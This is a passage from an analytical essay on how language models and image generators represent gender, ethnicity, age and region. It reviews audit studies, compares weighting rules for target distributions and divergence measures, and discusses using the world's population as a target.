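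*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these patterns language models follow. The researchers asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, and required each profile to state a gender and ethnicity. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model (1,000 from DeepSeek) and compared them with 2023 Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

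Within an occupation, the models mostly repeated one gender. In the median occupation, all of DeepSeek's and Mistral's workers had the same gender, as did 99% of GPT-4's and 89% of Gemini's. Gender entropy within an occupation averaged 0.66 bits in the real workforce, equivalent to an 83-to-17 split, and 0.15 bits in Mistral's output, equivalent to about 98 to 2. All four models ran at their default settings, which normally leave some randomness in word choice, so the repetition probably comes from very lopsided probabilities rather than a rule that always picks the most likely answer.

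The majority gender in the models' outputs matched the real majority in 137 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model. In most of these cases the models exaggerated an existing imbalance, showing truck drivers and electricians as more male than they are and nurses as more female.

In the other 27 combinations the majority flipped, in 20 of them towards women. Women are 23% of US chefs but made up between 59% and 100% of the generated ones, depending on the model. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce, and 78% of its engineers, compared with 15%. Repetition alone can't explain these results, or the mostly female chief executives that newer models produce, unless something first changed which gender was most likely. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that safety tuning overcorrected. Gadhia and colleagues found that tuning raised the odds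 of a female character, which fits that explanation, but neither study identifies which part of the tuning was responsible.

The models' overall lean is harder to determine. On a simple average across occupations, they show slightly too many women. In separate regressions for each model, evaluated at an occupation where about 36% of workers are women, the share of women is 7 to 11 points too high for three models and 8 points too low for Gemini. The regression that pools all four gives a share 6 points too low, which is hard to reconcile with the separate results. The shares for individual occupations are more reliable than any of these summaries.

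Ethnicity followed a different pattern. Averaged over occupations and models, the outputs underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9 relative to the workforce, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Some of the White shortfall arises because the Bureau counts a worker who is both White and Hispanic in both groups, so its shares add up to more than 100%, while fewer than 1% of the generated workers had more than one label. The four gaps sum to −11 instead of zero, so double counting probably accounts for around 11 points, mostly in the White figure. The shortfall of Black workers is smaller in points, but it removes nearly all of them from many occupations.

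Gemini's results show that outputs can be varied without being accurate. Its mix of ethnicities was almost as spread out as the real workforce's (1.26 bits against 1.32), yet it underrepresented White workers by 44 points, the largest shortfall in the by-model regressions. In some jobs, it also gave almost every worker the same ethnicity. For example, 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic, about twice the real share.

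### Stories about people

Language models have overrepresented White characters in stories. Shieh and colleagues tested five models from 2023 with 100 prompts about Americans at school, at work and in their private lives. They ran each prompt 1,000 times per model, producing 500,000 texts, and estimated the characters' race from their first names. When the prompt gave no character power over another, 71.0% to 84.1% of characters were White, depending on the model and the setting. Names associated with the Middle East and North Africa appeared in workplace stories at about a fifth of the expected rate.

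Part of the contrast with the worker profiles arises because the Census share that Shieh and colleagues used for comparison excludes White Hispanic people, while the Bureau's figure includes them. The form of the request probably matters too. A profile with an ethnicity field forces the model to choose a label, but a story needs only a name, and familiar American names such as Sarah and John belong mostly to White people. Both audits included GPT-4, so a difference in models can't be the whole explanation.

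The stories also show that a group can appear often but mostly in weaker roles. In half of the prompts, one character was in a stronger position than the other, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. Across the school stories of this kind, a character called Maria was the star 364 times and the struggling student 13,580 times, while a character called Sarah was the star 10,925 times and the struggling student 5,939 times. An auditor who counted both roles together might conclude that Latina students were well represented. A developer could match a population's shares exactly and still give one group nearly all the weaker roles.

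### Stories about animals

No labour statistics cover talking animals, and a writer can easily leave an animal's sex unstated. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination and the sampling temperature, and sorted the 23,800 resulting stories by the pronouns used for the animal. The animal was "it" or had no pronoun in 57.2% of the stories, was male in 40.6%, and was female in 2.2%.

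The models' stories lean male much more than human writing does. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) cites an analysis of 300 popular children's books in which male animals appeared twice as often as female ones, so about 33% of those with a stated sex were female. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people completed almost the same line, with a river as the destination. Of the animals they called "he" or "she", 25% were female, compared with 8% in the models' river stories. The respondents were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet, who found the survey through social media and email. These readers are a poor sampling frame for the English-speaking public, so the 25% is only a rough guide, but the gap is large.

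Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording contributes to the disappearance of female characters. Walsh told the press that the team's hypothesis is that AI companies use "it" or no pronoun to avoid gender bias when a character's sex is unclear. Their figures for each model allow a rough check, if the animals with a stated sex are separated from the rest:

| Source | Stories with "it" or no pronoun | Female share where sex is stated |
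|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 3% |
| Human survey | 46.7% | 25% |

If neutral wording mainly replaced female animals, the models that use it most should have the lowest female shares. Mistral fits this prediction, but OLMo 3 has both the most neutral wording and the highest female share, and GPT-5.1 has the least neutral wording and one of the lowest female shares. Six models are too few to establish a trend, and "it" is ordinary English for an animal, as the survey shows, so neutral wording is not necessarily a safety measure. The table still supports Finkley and colleagues' narrower point that an auditor who counts every neutral story as a success will miss a strong gender lean in the rest.

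The direction of the gender skew also depends on the subject. OLMo 3's characters skewed female when Gadhia and colleagues asked it for workers' life stories, but 78% of the animals it gave a sex were male. Finkley and colleagues expected developers to have tuned their models for stories about people's jobs but not about animals. That would explain why defaults reverse the imbalance in some occupations and exaggerate it among animals, although nobody outside the companies can confirm that this tuning took place.

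### Faces

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) audited eight image generators, four from Western developers and four from Chinese developers. Each model generated 1,000 photorealistic portraits of "a person", and then 1,000 each of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted and fearful person, for a total of 56,000 faces. Software estimated the sex, ethnicity and age of each face. In validation tests, it was right about sex 97% of the time and about broad ethnic group 90% of the time, so it can detect large imbalances but not small ones.

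When the prompt named no emotion, the most consistent skew was towards youth. In six of the eight models, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces. Three models produced more than 80% White faces. Whether a default reverses an imbalance or exaggerates it can depend on the population used for comparison. The researchers put the White share of the world's population at about 11%, so these three models turn a small global minority into a large majority, but compared with the United States population they exaggerate an existing majority.

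The share of women varied widely between models, from 3% of the faces from Proteus to 95% of those from SANA. The average over all eight models is 42%, which looks fairly balanced, but someone who uses only Proteus will rarely see a woman. Looking at sex, race and age separately can mislead in a similar way. FLUX produced 36% women and 8.8% Black people, but young Black women were 1.9% of its faces, against an expected share of about 5% of the world's population. Four of the models produced no young Black women in 1,000 attempts.

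Adding an emotion changed who appeared as well as their expression. Negative emotions shifted the faces towards White, middle-aged men. Software trained on human ratings also scored these faces as less attractive. It rated 46% of the disgusted faces as low in attractiveness, compared with 3.4% of those generated without an emotion. Correcting the mix of faces for "a person" would not necessarily correct it for "a sad person".

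When a prompt names a job, some image generators also exaggerate the job's real gender imbalance, while others reverse it. In a pilot study, *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025), Stable Diffusion XL Turbo and Grok-2 Image each produced ten images of chief executives, all men, and ten of nurses, all women. DALL·E 3 showed women in seven of its ten images of chief executives and three of its ten images of nurses. Ten images are weak evidence of a mild lean such as DALL·E 3's, because a generator equally likely to show a man or a woman would produce seven or more women about one time in six.

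### Whether an untouched default is neutral

Given how erratic these results are, a developer might leave the default alone. On this view, the developer imposes their own idea of who should appear only by adjusting the mix. This is Kruskal and Mosteller's "absence of selective forces". It has some appeal because nobody has to choose a target, defend a set of ethnic categories or explain why one group now appears more often and another less.

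Filtering and tuning have already changed who appears in a finished product's outputs, so there is no untouched state to return to. The version from before tuning isn't a usable alternative because it only continues text. If a developer makes no further adjustments, the effects of earlier ones remain, including effects that nobody intended.

A model can also have different defaults in different languages. When Wei and colleagues prompted Kolors, one of the Chinese image generators, in English for a person, 46.2% of the faces were women. When they used equally gender-neutral wording in Chinese, the share was 0.3%. The other three Chinese models showed no such drop. Anyone who calls Kolors's default neutral has to specify which figure they mean or accept both as neutral.

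Defaults may carry assumptions about people even when an image shows no one. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, used five models to generate 8,000 images of objects such as cars, laptops and sofas. Some prompts named only the object, and others added an audience, as in "car for women". They compared colours, shapes and other features using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance measure Zheng and colleagues also use. Objects generated without a named audience were closest to those for middle-aged people (0.222) and White people (0.234), and furthest from those for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295).

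Choi and colleagues conclude that the models' defaults implicitly overrepresent middle-aged and White people. But the figures are also consistent with "for middle-aged people" being a weak cue that evokes few stereotypes, so that adding it changes little. In that case, the plain car isn't especially suited to middle-aged people. On either reading, the models produce a special design for some customers and almost the plain car for others, which is hard to describe as neutral between them.

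A lottery is fair because every ticket has a known and equal chance, but training data gives no such guarantee. This undermines the defence that neutrality depends on aims rather than results, as in a lottery where one person wins everything but the organiser favours no one. Each group's share of the training data depends on who gets photographed, how people write captions and what a filter removes, and the models then distort those shares further. The default therefore can't be justified by claiming that it mirrors the real world, or even the data.

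Even if a model's default matched its training data, it would still need to be justified, as Zheng and colleagues ask of any target. That is hard to do because a default often doesn't describe any identifiable group of people.

The best argument for leaving a default alone is that a correction can do more harm than the original skew, especially if the developer applies it to every request without checking the results. When Choi and colleagues added instructions against stereotyping to their prompts, the differences between groups shrank, but so did the variety within each group, because the models converged on one safe design. A developer with no better tool might reasonably keep the default. This argument will weaken as models get better at following a stated distribution, and it applies only while the developer lacks a target it can defend.

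## Equal weight for persons or for categories

A developer who has chosen a population still has to decide what share of the outputs each group should get. Suppose the population is 60% group A, 30% group B and 10% group C. At least three rules could turn those figures into a target distribution.

Equal-person weighting gives each member of the population the same weight, so the groups get 60%, 30% and 10% of the outputs. The argument for it is a presumption of equality, under which each resident should count the same unless there is a good reason to count one for more than another. Zheng and colleagues adopt this rule and conclude that the target should be the same for every role. A prompt for a nurse in Brazil leaves the same attributes unspecified as a prompt for an engineer in Brazil, and they see no reason to weight Brazilians differently in the two cases.

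Equal-category weighting gives each group the same share, so three groups get a third each. Its supporters can argue that pictures of doctors show people what a doctor can look like, and that no group should appear as the normal case with the others as exceptions. The rule also works without population data. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a tool that rewrites image prompts to match a stated target. When the tool finds no reliable statistics, as for "a smiling person", it defaults to equal shares for six skin types.

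A minimum share guarantees every group a fixed part of the outputs and usually divides the rest in proportion to size. With a minimum of 20%, C gets 20%, and A and B split the remaining 80% two to one. The rationale is that almost never appearing is a harm in itself, while a large group loses little if its share falls from 60% to 53%.

| Rule | A | B | C | Weight of a C member relative to an A member | Sets of four pictures with no C |
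|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal persons | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1 | 66% |
| 20% minimum | 53% | 27% | 20% | 2.25 | 41% |
| Equal categories | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6 | 20% |

A member's weight is their group's share of the outputs divided by its share of the population. Under equal categories, the weight is 3.33 for a member of C and 0.56 for a member of A, and the factor of six is the ratio of the two. The figures in the last column hold if the system draws each picture independently.

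### Splitting a category

Suppose a statistical office starts to report A as two categories, A1 and A2. Equal-category weighting then gives each of the four categories a quarter of the outputs. A's total rises from a third to a half, and B and C each drop from a third to a quarter, although the population has not changed. Under equal-person weighting, A's total stays at 60% no matter how many categories it is split into.

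This problem arises in practice with official statistics. The Canadian census table that Zheng and colleagues use has 12 categories for "visible minorities" and one for everyone else, who make up 73.5% of the population. Weighting the categories equally would give that majority 7.7% of the outputs. If the table had only two categories, visible minorities and everyone else, the same rule would give the majority 50%.

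Philosophers know this difficulty from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Those probabilities also depend on how someone divides the cases, as with the bearded and clean-shaven doctors. Defenders of equal categories can reply that ethnic and religious groups are not arbitrary divisions, since people identify with these groups and treat others differently because of them, which is not true of beards. This reply rules out arbitrary splits, but it doesn't settle disputes such as whether Canada's Korean and Japanese residents should count as two groups or as part of one.

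Equal-person weighting also relies on a kind of indifference, but among people, who are much harder to subdivide than categories. It still depends partly on how categories are drawn. Someone with parents from two groups could count as half a member of each or as a member of a third, "mixed" category, and this choice changes the groups' shares.

Religion in Egypt is a harder case for equal categories. Zheng and colleagues use data with seven religious categories. About 95% of Egyptians are Muslim and 5% are Christian, and each of the other five categories contains less than 0.01% of the population. Equal-category weighting would give those five categories 71% of the characters. A defender could exclude very small categories, but the rule would then depend partly on population size. For sex, the choice between weighting persons and categories equally hardly matters, since women are 48% to 52%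 of residents in all 12 places in the study.

### Whether small groups need more than their share

The best argument for showing a group above its population share is again that people see pictures in small sets. If C makes up 10% of all pictures, at most 40% of sets of four can include a member of C, even if the system plans each set as a whole. Anyone who wants most users to see C must therefore show C above its population share.

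This supports a minimum share better than it supports equal categories. If the system plans its sets, a 25% share is enough to include one member of C in every set of four. Raising the share to a third would not further serve this purpose.

A minimum share also depends on the categories used. Guaranteeing 5% to each of Canada's 12 visible-minority categories, for example, would leave at most 40% for the other 73.5% of Canadians. Zheng and colleagues add that a call for more visibility doesn't yet set a target. Someone still has to specify which groups the minimum covers, how high it is and which groups give up part of their share.

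They also warn against assuming that small groups are disadvantaged. South Africa's census has four population groups, so weighting them equally would cut the share of Black Africans from 82% to 25% and raise the share of White people from 7% to 25%, a result that few people who want more diverse pictures intend.

### Measuring the distance

To compare outputs with any of these targets, Zheng and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure defined earlier as the entropy of the average of two distributions minus the average of their entropies. For two categories with shares *p* and 1 − *p*, the entropy is

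H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Suppose 90% of a system's characters are women and the target is an even split. The average of the two distributions is 70% women, so the divergence is

H(0.7) − ½[H(0.9) + H(0.5)] = 0.881 − ½(0.469 + 1) = 0.15

Against a target of 33% women, the average is 61.5%, and the divergence is

H(0.615) − ½[H(0.9) + H(0.33)] = 0.961 − ½(0.469 + 0.915) = 0.27

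The same outputs therefore score almost twice as badly against the second target. The scale is not linear. Against an even split, outputs with 60% women score 0.007, those with 70% score 0.03 and those with 90% score 0.15, so a gap that viewers would notice can still produce a small score. The maximum score is 1 with base-2 logarithms and 0.69 with natural logarithms, so two audits are comparable only if they use the same base.

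The divergence also ignores any order among the categories, which matters for age and skin tone. If a target calls for the third of ten skin tones and every picture shows the fourth, the score is 1, the same as if every picture showed the tenth. *DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore also uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become the other. If neighbouring tones are one step apart, the distance is one step when every picture shows the fourth tone and seven steps when every picture shows the tenth.

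### The AP-Bench experiment

AP-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built to apply their scheme of declared uses, shows how much the weighting rule can matter. Six models wrote short stories and character sketches about a doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner in each of 12 places, including the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and China. One version of each prompt left the character's attributes open, and the other required the model to choose and state the character's gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Running every combination 30 times produced 51,840 texts.

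A separate language model then recorded each attribute, using only explicit statements about the main character. The researchers scored the texts twice, first against each group's share of residents (equal weight for persons) and then against equal shares for each category. The table shows the results for prompts that required the attributes. The composite scores average ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and leave out gender. The last column shows the average change, up or down, in the score of a single cell, which is one attribute for one role, place and text format.

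| Model | Divergence from residents | Divergence from equal categories | Change in composite | Mean change per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.508 | 0.462 | −0.046 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.554 | 0.486 | −0.068 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.556 | 0.487 | −0.069 | 0.311 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.561 | 0.493 | −0.068 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.558 | −0.041 | 0.330 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.606 | 0.536 | −0.070 | 0.333 |

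Changing the comparator from residents to equal categories shifts single cells by about 0.3 on average, but many move in opposite directions, so each composite falls by only 0.04 to 0.07. The score for a batch of Egyptian characters who are all Muslim would rise from 0.02 to 0.69, while the score for a batch of American characters who are all gay or lesbian would fall from 0.93 to 0.55. If an auditor passed every cell below a cut-off of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, the change would reverse 12.8% to 40.0% of the verdicts, depending on the model and the cut-off.

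The composites also hide large differences between attributes. Divergence from residents was 0.23 to 0.34 for religion, 0.38 to 0.60 for ethnicity and 0.78 to 0.93 for sexual orientation. At least 94% of residents are straight in each of the six places with usable data, so scores that high mean that most of the characters were not straight. The prompt probably contributed to this. Writers seldom mention that a character is straight, so an instruction to state the orientation may make a model more likely to choose an unusual one.

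The experiment's most important limit is that most of its results come from prompts that required the attributes, so they don't show what the models do when a prompt doesn't ask for them. Without that requirement, gender was the only attribute the texts stated often enough to score, and its divergence from residents ranged from 0.116 for Gemini to 0.291 for GPT-5.6.

A follow-up with 6,480 new character sketches confirmed that asking models to state a character's attributes changes how often they make the character a woman. Gemini made 79% of its characters women when the prompt didn't mention gender, 48% when it had to state gender alone and 67% when it had to state all four attributes. Qwen's share rose from 57% to 79% and then 86% in the same three conditions.

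Other limits affect the size of the scores more than the main conclusion. All the main prompts were in English. Only 28 of the 60 planned cells for ethnicity had enough usable labels from every model, compared with 131 of 132 for religion, yet both attributes count equally in the composite. Weighting every cell equally instead lowers the composites to between 0.459 and 0.542. One author checked the automatic labels on a sample of 432 texts and found good agreement, but no second person checked them. These limits don't undermine the finding about comparators, because the texts and labels were identical on both sides of the swap.

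### Which attributes and whose categories

Nobody can balance every attribute, so someone has to choose a few. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* that 27 attributes produce over 7 billion combined groups, nearly one for every person alive. Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024) call the choice of attributes inherently social and political in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*.

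Audits tend to measure sex and ethnicity, for which statistics and automatic classifiers exist, so they can overlook other skews. For example, when Jung and colleagues asked three image generators for a person with a disability, all three showed a far higher share of wheelchair users than in US health statistics.

Ethnic categories also differ between countries. Brazil's census puts 45% of the population in the category *parda*, or brown, which has no counterpart in the US census. The US table lists Hispanic people separately and divides everyone else by race. South Africa counts 8% of its people as Coloured, an official category there and an offensive word in many other places. Zheng and colleagues therefore kept each country's own categories. This makes the targets meaningful locally, but an "equal share" then differs from one country to the next. Categories for sexual orientation differ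 too. Canada's data has three, one of which combines bisexual and pansexual people, and the US data has four, so equal-category weighting would make 33% of Canadian characters straight and 25% of American ones.

Models don't always use census categories either. In the five places with usable ethnic data, 28.7% of Claude Sonnet 5's texts stated an ethnicity that the researchers could not match to the local census, compared with 1.4% of Qwen's. The main scores leave those texts out, which could make a model look closer to the target or further from it.

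### Skin tone and ethnicity

An auditor of generated pictures can measure skin tone instead of ethnicity. Nizam and Davis do this even when their target comes from ethnic statistics. Labour and census tables report ethnicity, so their tool writes prompts such as "a doctor who is Asian", but they classify the skin tone in the resulting picture because appearance is not a reliable guide to ethnicity. They accept that matching an ethnic target doesn't guarantee any particular mix of skin tones. People counted as Asian or Hispanic in a census can have very light or very dark skin, so a generator could meet an ethnic target while showing only the lightest-skinned members of every group.

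Bonna and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in DALL·E 3. They asked it to illustrate invented headlines about career success, and used a program that counted the people shown and dropped each category once its quota was full. When they balanced ethnicity, the balance of men and women also improved, but the range of skin tones narrowed. A developer who cares about both ethnicity and skin tone therefore has to check both.

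The problem of splitting categories also applies to skin-tone scales. Bonna and colleagues use the ten-step Monk scale and group its steps into three light tones, three medium and four dark. Equal shares for the ten tones would make 40% of the people dark-skinned, while equal shares for the three groups would lower that to 33%.

### Combinations of attributes

Matching each attribute separately can leave out combinations of them. Two pictures of White men and two of Black women are evenly split by sex and by ethnicity, but include no Black men and no White women. The missing combination can also involve status. DALL·E 3 illustrated the headline "From School Janitor to Esteemed School Superintendent" with two panels meant to show the same person. The janitor was Black and the superintendent was White, so a count by ethnicity would be even.

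Formal work on the subject began with a different task, reconstructing a picture from a degraded copy. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) proposed that members of every group should be equally likely to be reconstructed as members of that group, so that a blurred woman comes out as a woman as often as a blurred man comes out as a man. They also defined proportional representation, under which each group's share of the outputs equals its share of the original pictures. *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (2024) objects that these conditions don't ensure variety within groups, since a system could meet them by returning one identical dog for every blurred dog and a wide variety of cats for the blurred cats.

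Oesterling and colleagues extended proportional representation to combinations of attributes, initially for image search. In its simplest form, their measure is the largest gap for any group on a list:

MPR = max over groups *g* of | share of *g* in the outputs − share of *g* in the reference set |

MPR stands for multi-group proportional representation. The list of groups can include combinations, such as older Black women. In the example of the four pictures, MPR is 0 if the list contains only single attributes and the reference set is evenly split. If the list includes the four combinations of sex and ethnicity, and each makes up 25% of the reference set, MPR is 0.25. The measure works with either weighting rule, since the reference set can match a population or give every group the same share.

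Balancing combinations of sex and ethnicity is harder than measuring them. Oesterling and colleagues retrieved 50 face photographs for each of ten occupations, aiming for an even mix of two sexes and five ethnic categories. Ordinary search returned 68% men. Their method returned exactly 50% men and 20% from each ethnic category, but the combinations, which should each have made up 10%, ranged from 7% for Asian women to 13% for Asian men. This was still much closer to even than ordinary search, which returned 21% Indian men and 3% Indian women.

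Jung and colleagues applied the measure to generated images and found that correcting for gender alone left large gaps in other attributes. On their scale, where 0 is a perfect match, one such method reduced the average gap across several occupations from 1.18 to 0.27 when they counted only gender, but only from 1.89 to 1.32 when they counted gender, age and ethnicity together. Another gender correction gave a wider gap than the unmodified model for pictures of chief executives when they counted ethnicity as well as gender. Their own method reduced the two averages to 0.08 and 0.25, but they had trained it to minimise this measure.

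Matching combinations still poses two practical problems. First, an auditor needs data on the combinations themselves, which can't be calculated from separate figures for each attribute. Women live longer than men, for example, so multiplying women's share of a population by the share of people over 80 gives too few old women. Second, the sample for each combination quickly becomes small. Two sexes, five ethnic categories and four age bands make 40 combinations, so a thousand evenly mixed pictures would contain about 25 of each, too few to detect anything but a large gap. An auditor with a limited budget would do better to choose in advance the few combinations that matter most for the product and test those properly.

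## The world's population

Giving each person equal weight still leaves open which people to count. The most inclusive answer is everyone alive. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A request such as "draw a person" names no place.
2. Nobody has a greater claim to be shown than anybody else because of where they live.
3. If a system has no reason to favour some people over others, it should give each of them the same chance of being the person shown.
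4. Over many requests, the outputs should therefore follow the world's population.

The second premise expresses the argument's central value, that people have equal standing whatever their country. Many people think a government may put its own citizens first, but the developer of an image generator has no citizens, so it can't defend favouring one country's people in that way.

Someone could accept equal standing and still reject the third premise, because they might think equal standing requires only that no group be missing or demeaned. A minimum share for each group could achieve that. The person in the picture is also invented, so a "chance of being shown" can only mean the chance that the figure shares one's attributes. We can't get numbers from the argument until someone chooses which attributes matter.

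### One hundred images of "a person"

The United Nations publishes the standard population estimates. INED, the French institute for demographic studies, uses them in its table *All countries*, which puts the world's population in 2026 at 8.30 billion.

| Region | Share of world population | People in 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.6% | 59 |
| Africa | 19.1% | 19 |
| Europe | 9.0% | 9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8.1% | 8 |
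| Northern America | 4.7% | 5 |
| Oceania | 0.6% | 0 |

Based on the regional totals in INED's *Projections by continent*, about 25 of the 59 people in Asia would be in Southern Asia, 20 in Eastern Asia and 9 in South-Eastern Asia. If the system drew each person independently, 43% of such sets would include someone from Oceania.

About half of the 100 people would be women, and 11 would be 65 or older. Around 63 would be under 40, according to the UN figures that Wei and colleagues used to audit eight image generators. In those generators' portraits of "a person", 79% to 100% of the faces looked under 40.

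The mix of regions also depends on the age requested. Africa has 19% of all people but 28% of those under 25, according to the Pew Research Center. INED's figures imply that 7% of people aged 65 or older live in Africa, while 18% live in Europe. A system that followed the world's population would therefore place "a teenager" in Africa far more often than "a pensioner", and using the same regional shares for every age would be wrong for both.

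### The DALL·E 2 change of 2022

In July 2022, after early users of its image generator DALL·E 2 had flagged biased pictures, OpenAI announced a technique to make images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population" (*Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*). The technique applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique as without it.

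That result shows that users noticed more variety, but not that the variety matched the world's population. A generator that gave six ethnic groups equal shares might have done just as well. The announcement included no target shares, and its example was ambiguous. Half of the world's people are female, but most firefighters are men, and OpenAI did not say which fact the images should reflect.

### The people who use the product

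A developer might also want a worldwide mix because its customers live all over the world. This is a different argument because it counts only the product's users, not the whole population. It would leave out a farmer in a country where the product is unavailable, as well as most young children. The target would also differ between products and change as each one gained or lost customers.

Users of AI are somewhat more concentrated in rich countries than people in general. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), reported Microsoft's estimates for the second quarter of 2026. They put the share of working-age people who use AI at 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 16.2% in the Global South. If these averages weight countries by population, the North's share *n* of working-age people follows from

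28.8*n* + 16.2(1 − *n*) = 18.8

which gives *n* = 0.21. The North's share of users is then 0.21 × 28.8 / 18.8, or about 32%. A set of 100 images matched to users would show 32 people from the North, compared with 21 in a set matched to the working-age population. The rate in the United States was 33.0%, so a working-age American would count for about 1.8 times the world average.

According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, first-quarter rates were 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South. The gap then grew by half a percentage point, but the North's rate stayed at about 1.8 times the South's, so the make-up of the user population barely changed.

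These estimates come from activity on Microsoft's own platforms, scaled up to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and China is so populous that an error there could change the totals. Individual products' users are also spread differently across countries. India had 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. That is about 12.5% of the users, while about 18% of the world's people live in India.

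### Requests that imply a place

A request can imply a place without naming it, which weakens the first premise. "A sheriff leaning on his patrol car" suggests the United States, and "a barrister in a wig" suggests England or a country with a similar legal tradition. If pictures of the sheriff followed the world's population, most would be set in Asia, which is not what the user meant.

A defender can reply that the world's population is the target only when a request contains no clue about place. But if every clue counts, hardly any request qualifies, because the language of a request is a clue. "Draw a doctor" written in Finnish probably comes from Finland.

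The defender could count only clues about the scene. A sheriff is part of the scene, whereas the use of Finnish is a fact about the person asking, and adapting outputs to the user's country needs a separate argument. This distinction seems workable, and it leaves the world's population as a candidate for many ordinary requests, including "a person", "a doctor" and "a family at dinner".

### Mixing people or varying the place

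A worldwide mix of people within one scene may match no actual place. Baum and Villasenor point out that realistic pictures of "a street scene in Reykjavik" and "a street scene in Tokyo" have to reflect the ethnic make-up of those cities. Both prompts name a city, so the argument for a worldwide target doesn't apply to them. But the problem remains when the prompt is just "a street scene", because any real street is in a particular place, and hardly any street has passers-by who are 59% Asian, 19% African and 9% European.

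A system can avoid this problem by varying the place between images instead of mixing people within each one. It first picks a place at random, with a probability equal to that place's share of the world's population, and then fills the scene with people typical of that place. Over many images, the share of people with attribute *a* is

share of *a* = Σ *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ(*a*)

where *w*ₖ is the share of the world's people who live in place *k*, and *p*ₖ(*a*) is the share of those residents who have the attribute. If every scene shows the same number of people, this total equals the attribute's share of the world's population. Drawing each passer-by separately from the whole world gives the same total, but the individual pictures look very different. In a street scene with five people, all five would come from the same region only 7% of the time. When the system picks the place first, a street in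 Tokyo looks like Tokyo, and a street in Toronto still shows a mix because Toronto has one.

Varying the place from picture to picture can leave whole regions out of the few pictures a user sees. In 43% of sets of four, no picture would be set in Africa. If the system mixed five people within each picture, only about 1% of sets would include nobody from Africa. A developer who mainly wants every user to see variety therefore has some reason to mix people within pictures. Mixing is also realistic for an airport or an international conference, and it suits a poster meant to represent humanity.

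For an ordinary street, office or family, varying where the scene is set is better, because it treats people in different countries equally without inventing a mix of people that exists nowhere. DALL·E 3 did nearly the opposite in Baum and Villasenor's tests, mixing people within some group scenes but not across its separate pictures of "a successful person". Baum and Villasenor thought those pictures should vary as a collection. In 2024, Google's Gemini also mixed people within scenes, including historical scenes where the mix was plainly wrong.

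### Missing statistics

Nobody has worldwide figures for most roles. Even the OECD's figures for doctors leave out India and China. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI outputs to match the world's doctors, but the argument from equal standing is about people in general, and the UN estimates the sex and age makeup of every country's population.

A global target is harder to set for ethnicity. Wei and colleagues found no global statistics on race, so they assigned each country's population to one of four groups and used census data to refine the figures for countries such as the United States and Canada. They counted everyone in Latin America as "Others", so a White Argentinian doesn't count as White. That category also includes Indians and people from the Middle East, and UN regional totals suggest it covers over 40% of humanity. A generator could match the target even if everyone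 it showed from this category were Mexican.

Finer categories would be hard to check in pictures. In a small test by Wei and colleagues, 19 raters identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another.

Picking the place first reduces the need for global statistics on ethnicity, because the first step requires only each country's population and the second can use the country's own census categories. But Zheng and colleagues found usable ethnic data in only five of their 12 places, so the second step would often rely on how the model depicts a country's people by default. The missing data is not a reason to choose a different target population, but it does limit what a developer can honestly claim. A developer could record which countries its system picked and show that they followed the UN's figures,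 but it could not show the same for ethnicity.

### Which places the outputs resemble

*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023) is an early study of whether generated images look like the places where people live. The images came from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion and showed ten common things, including a house, a road, a kitchen and a wedding. In 27 countries, 540 participants rated how well each image reflected their own surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent").

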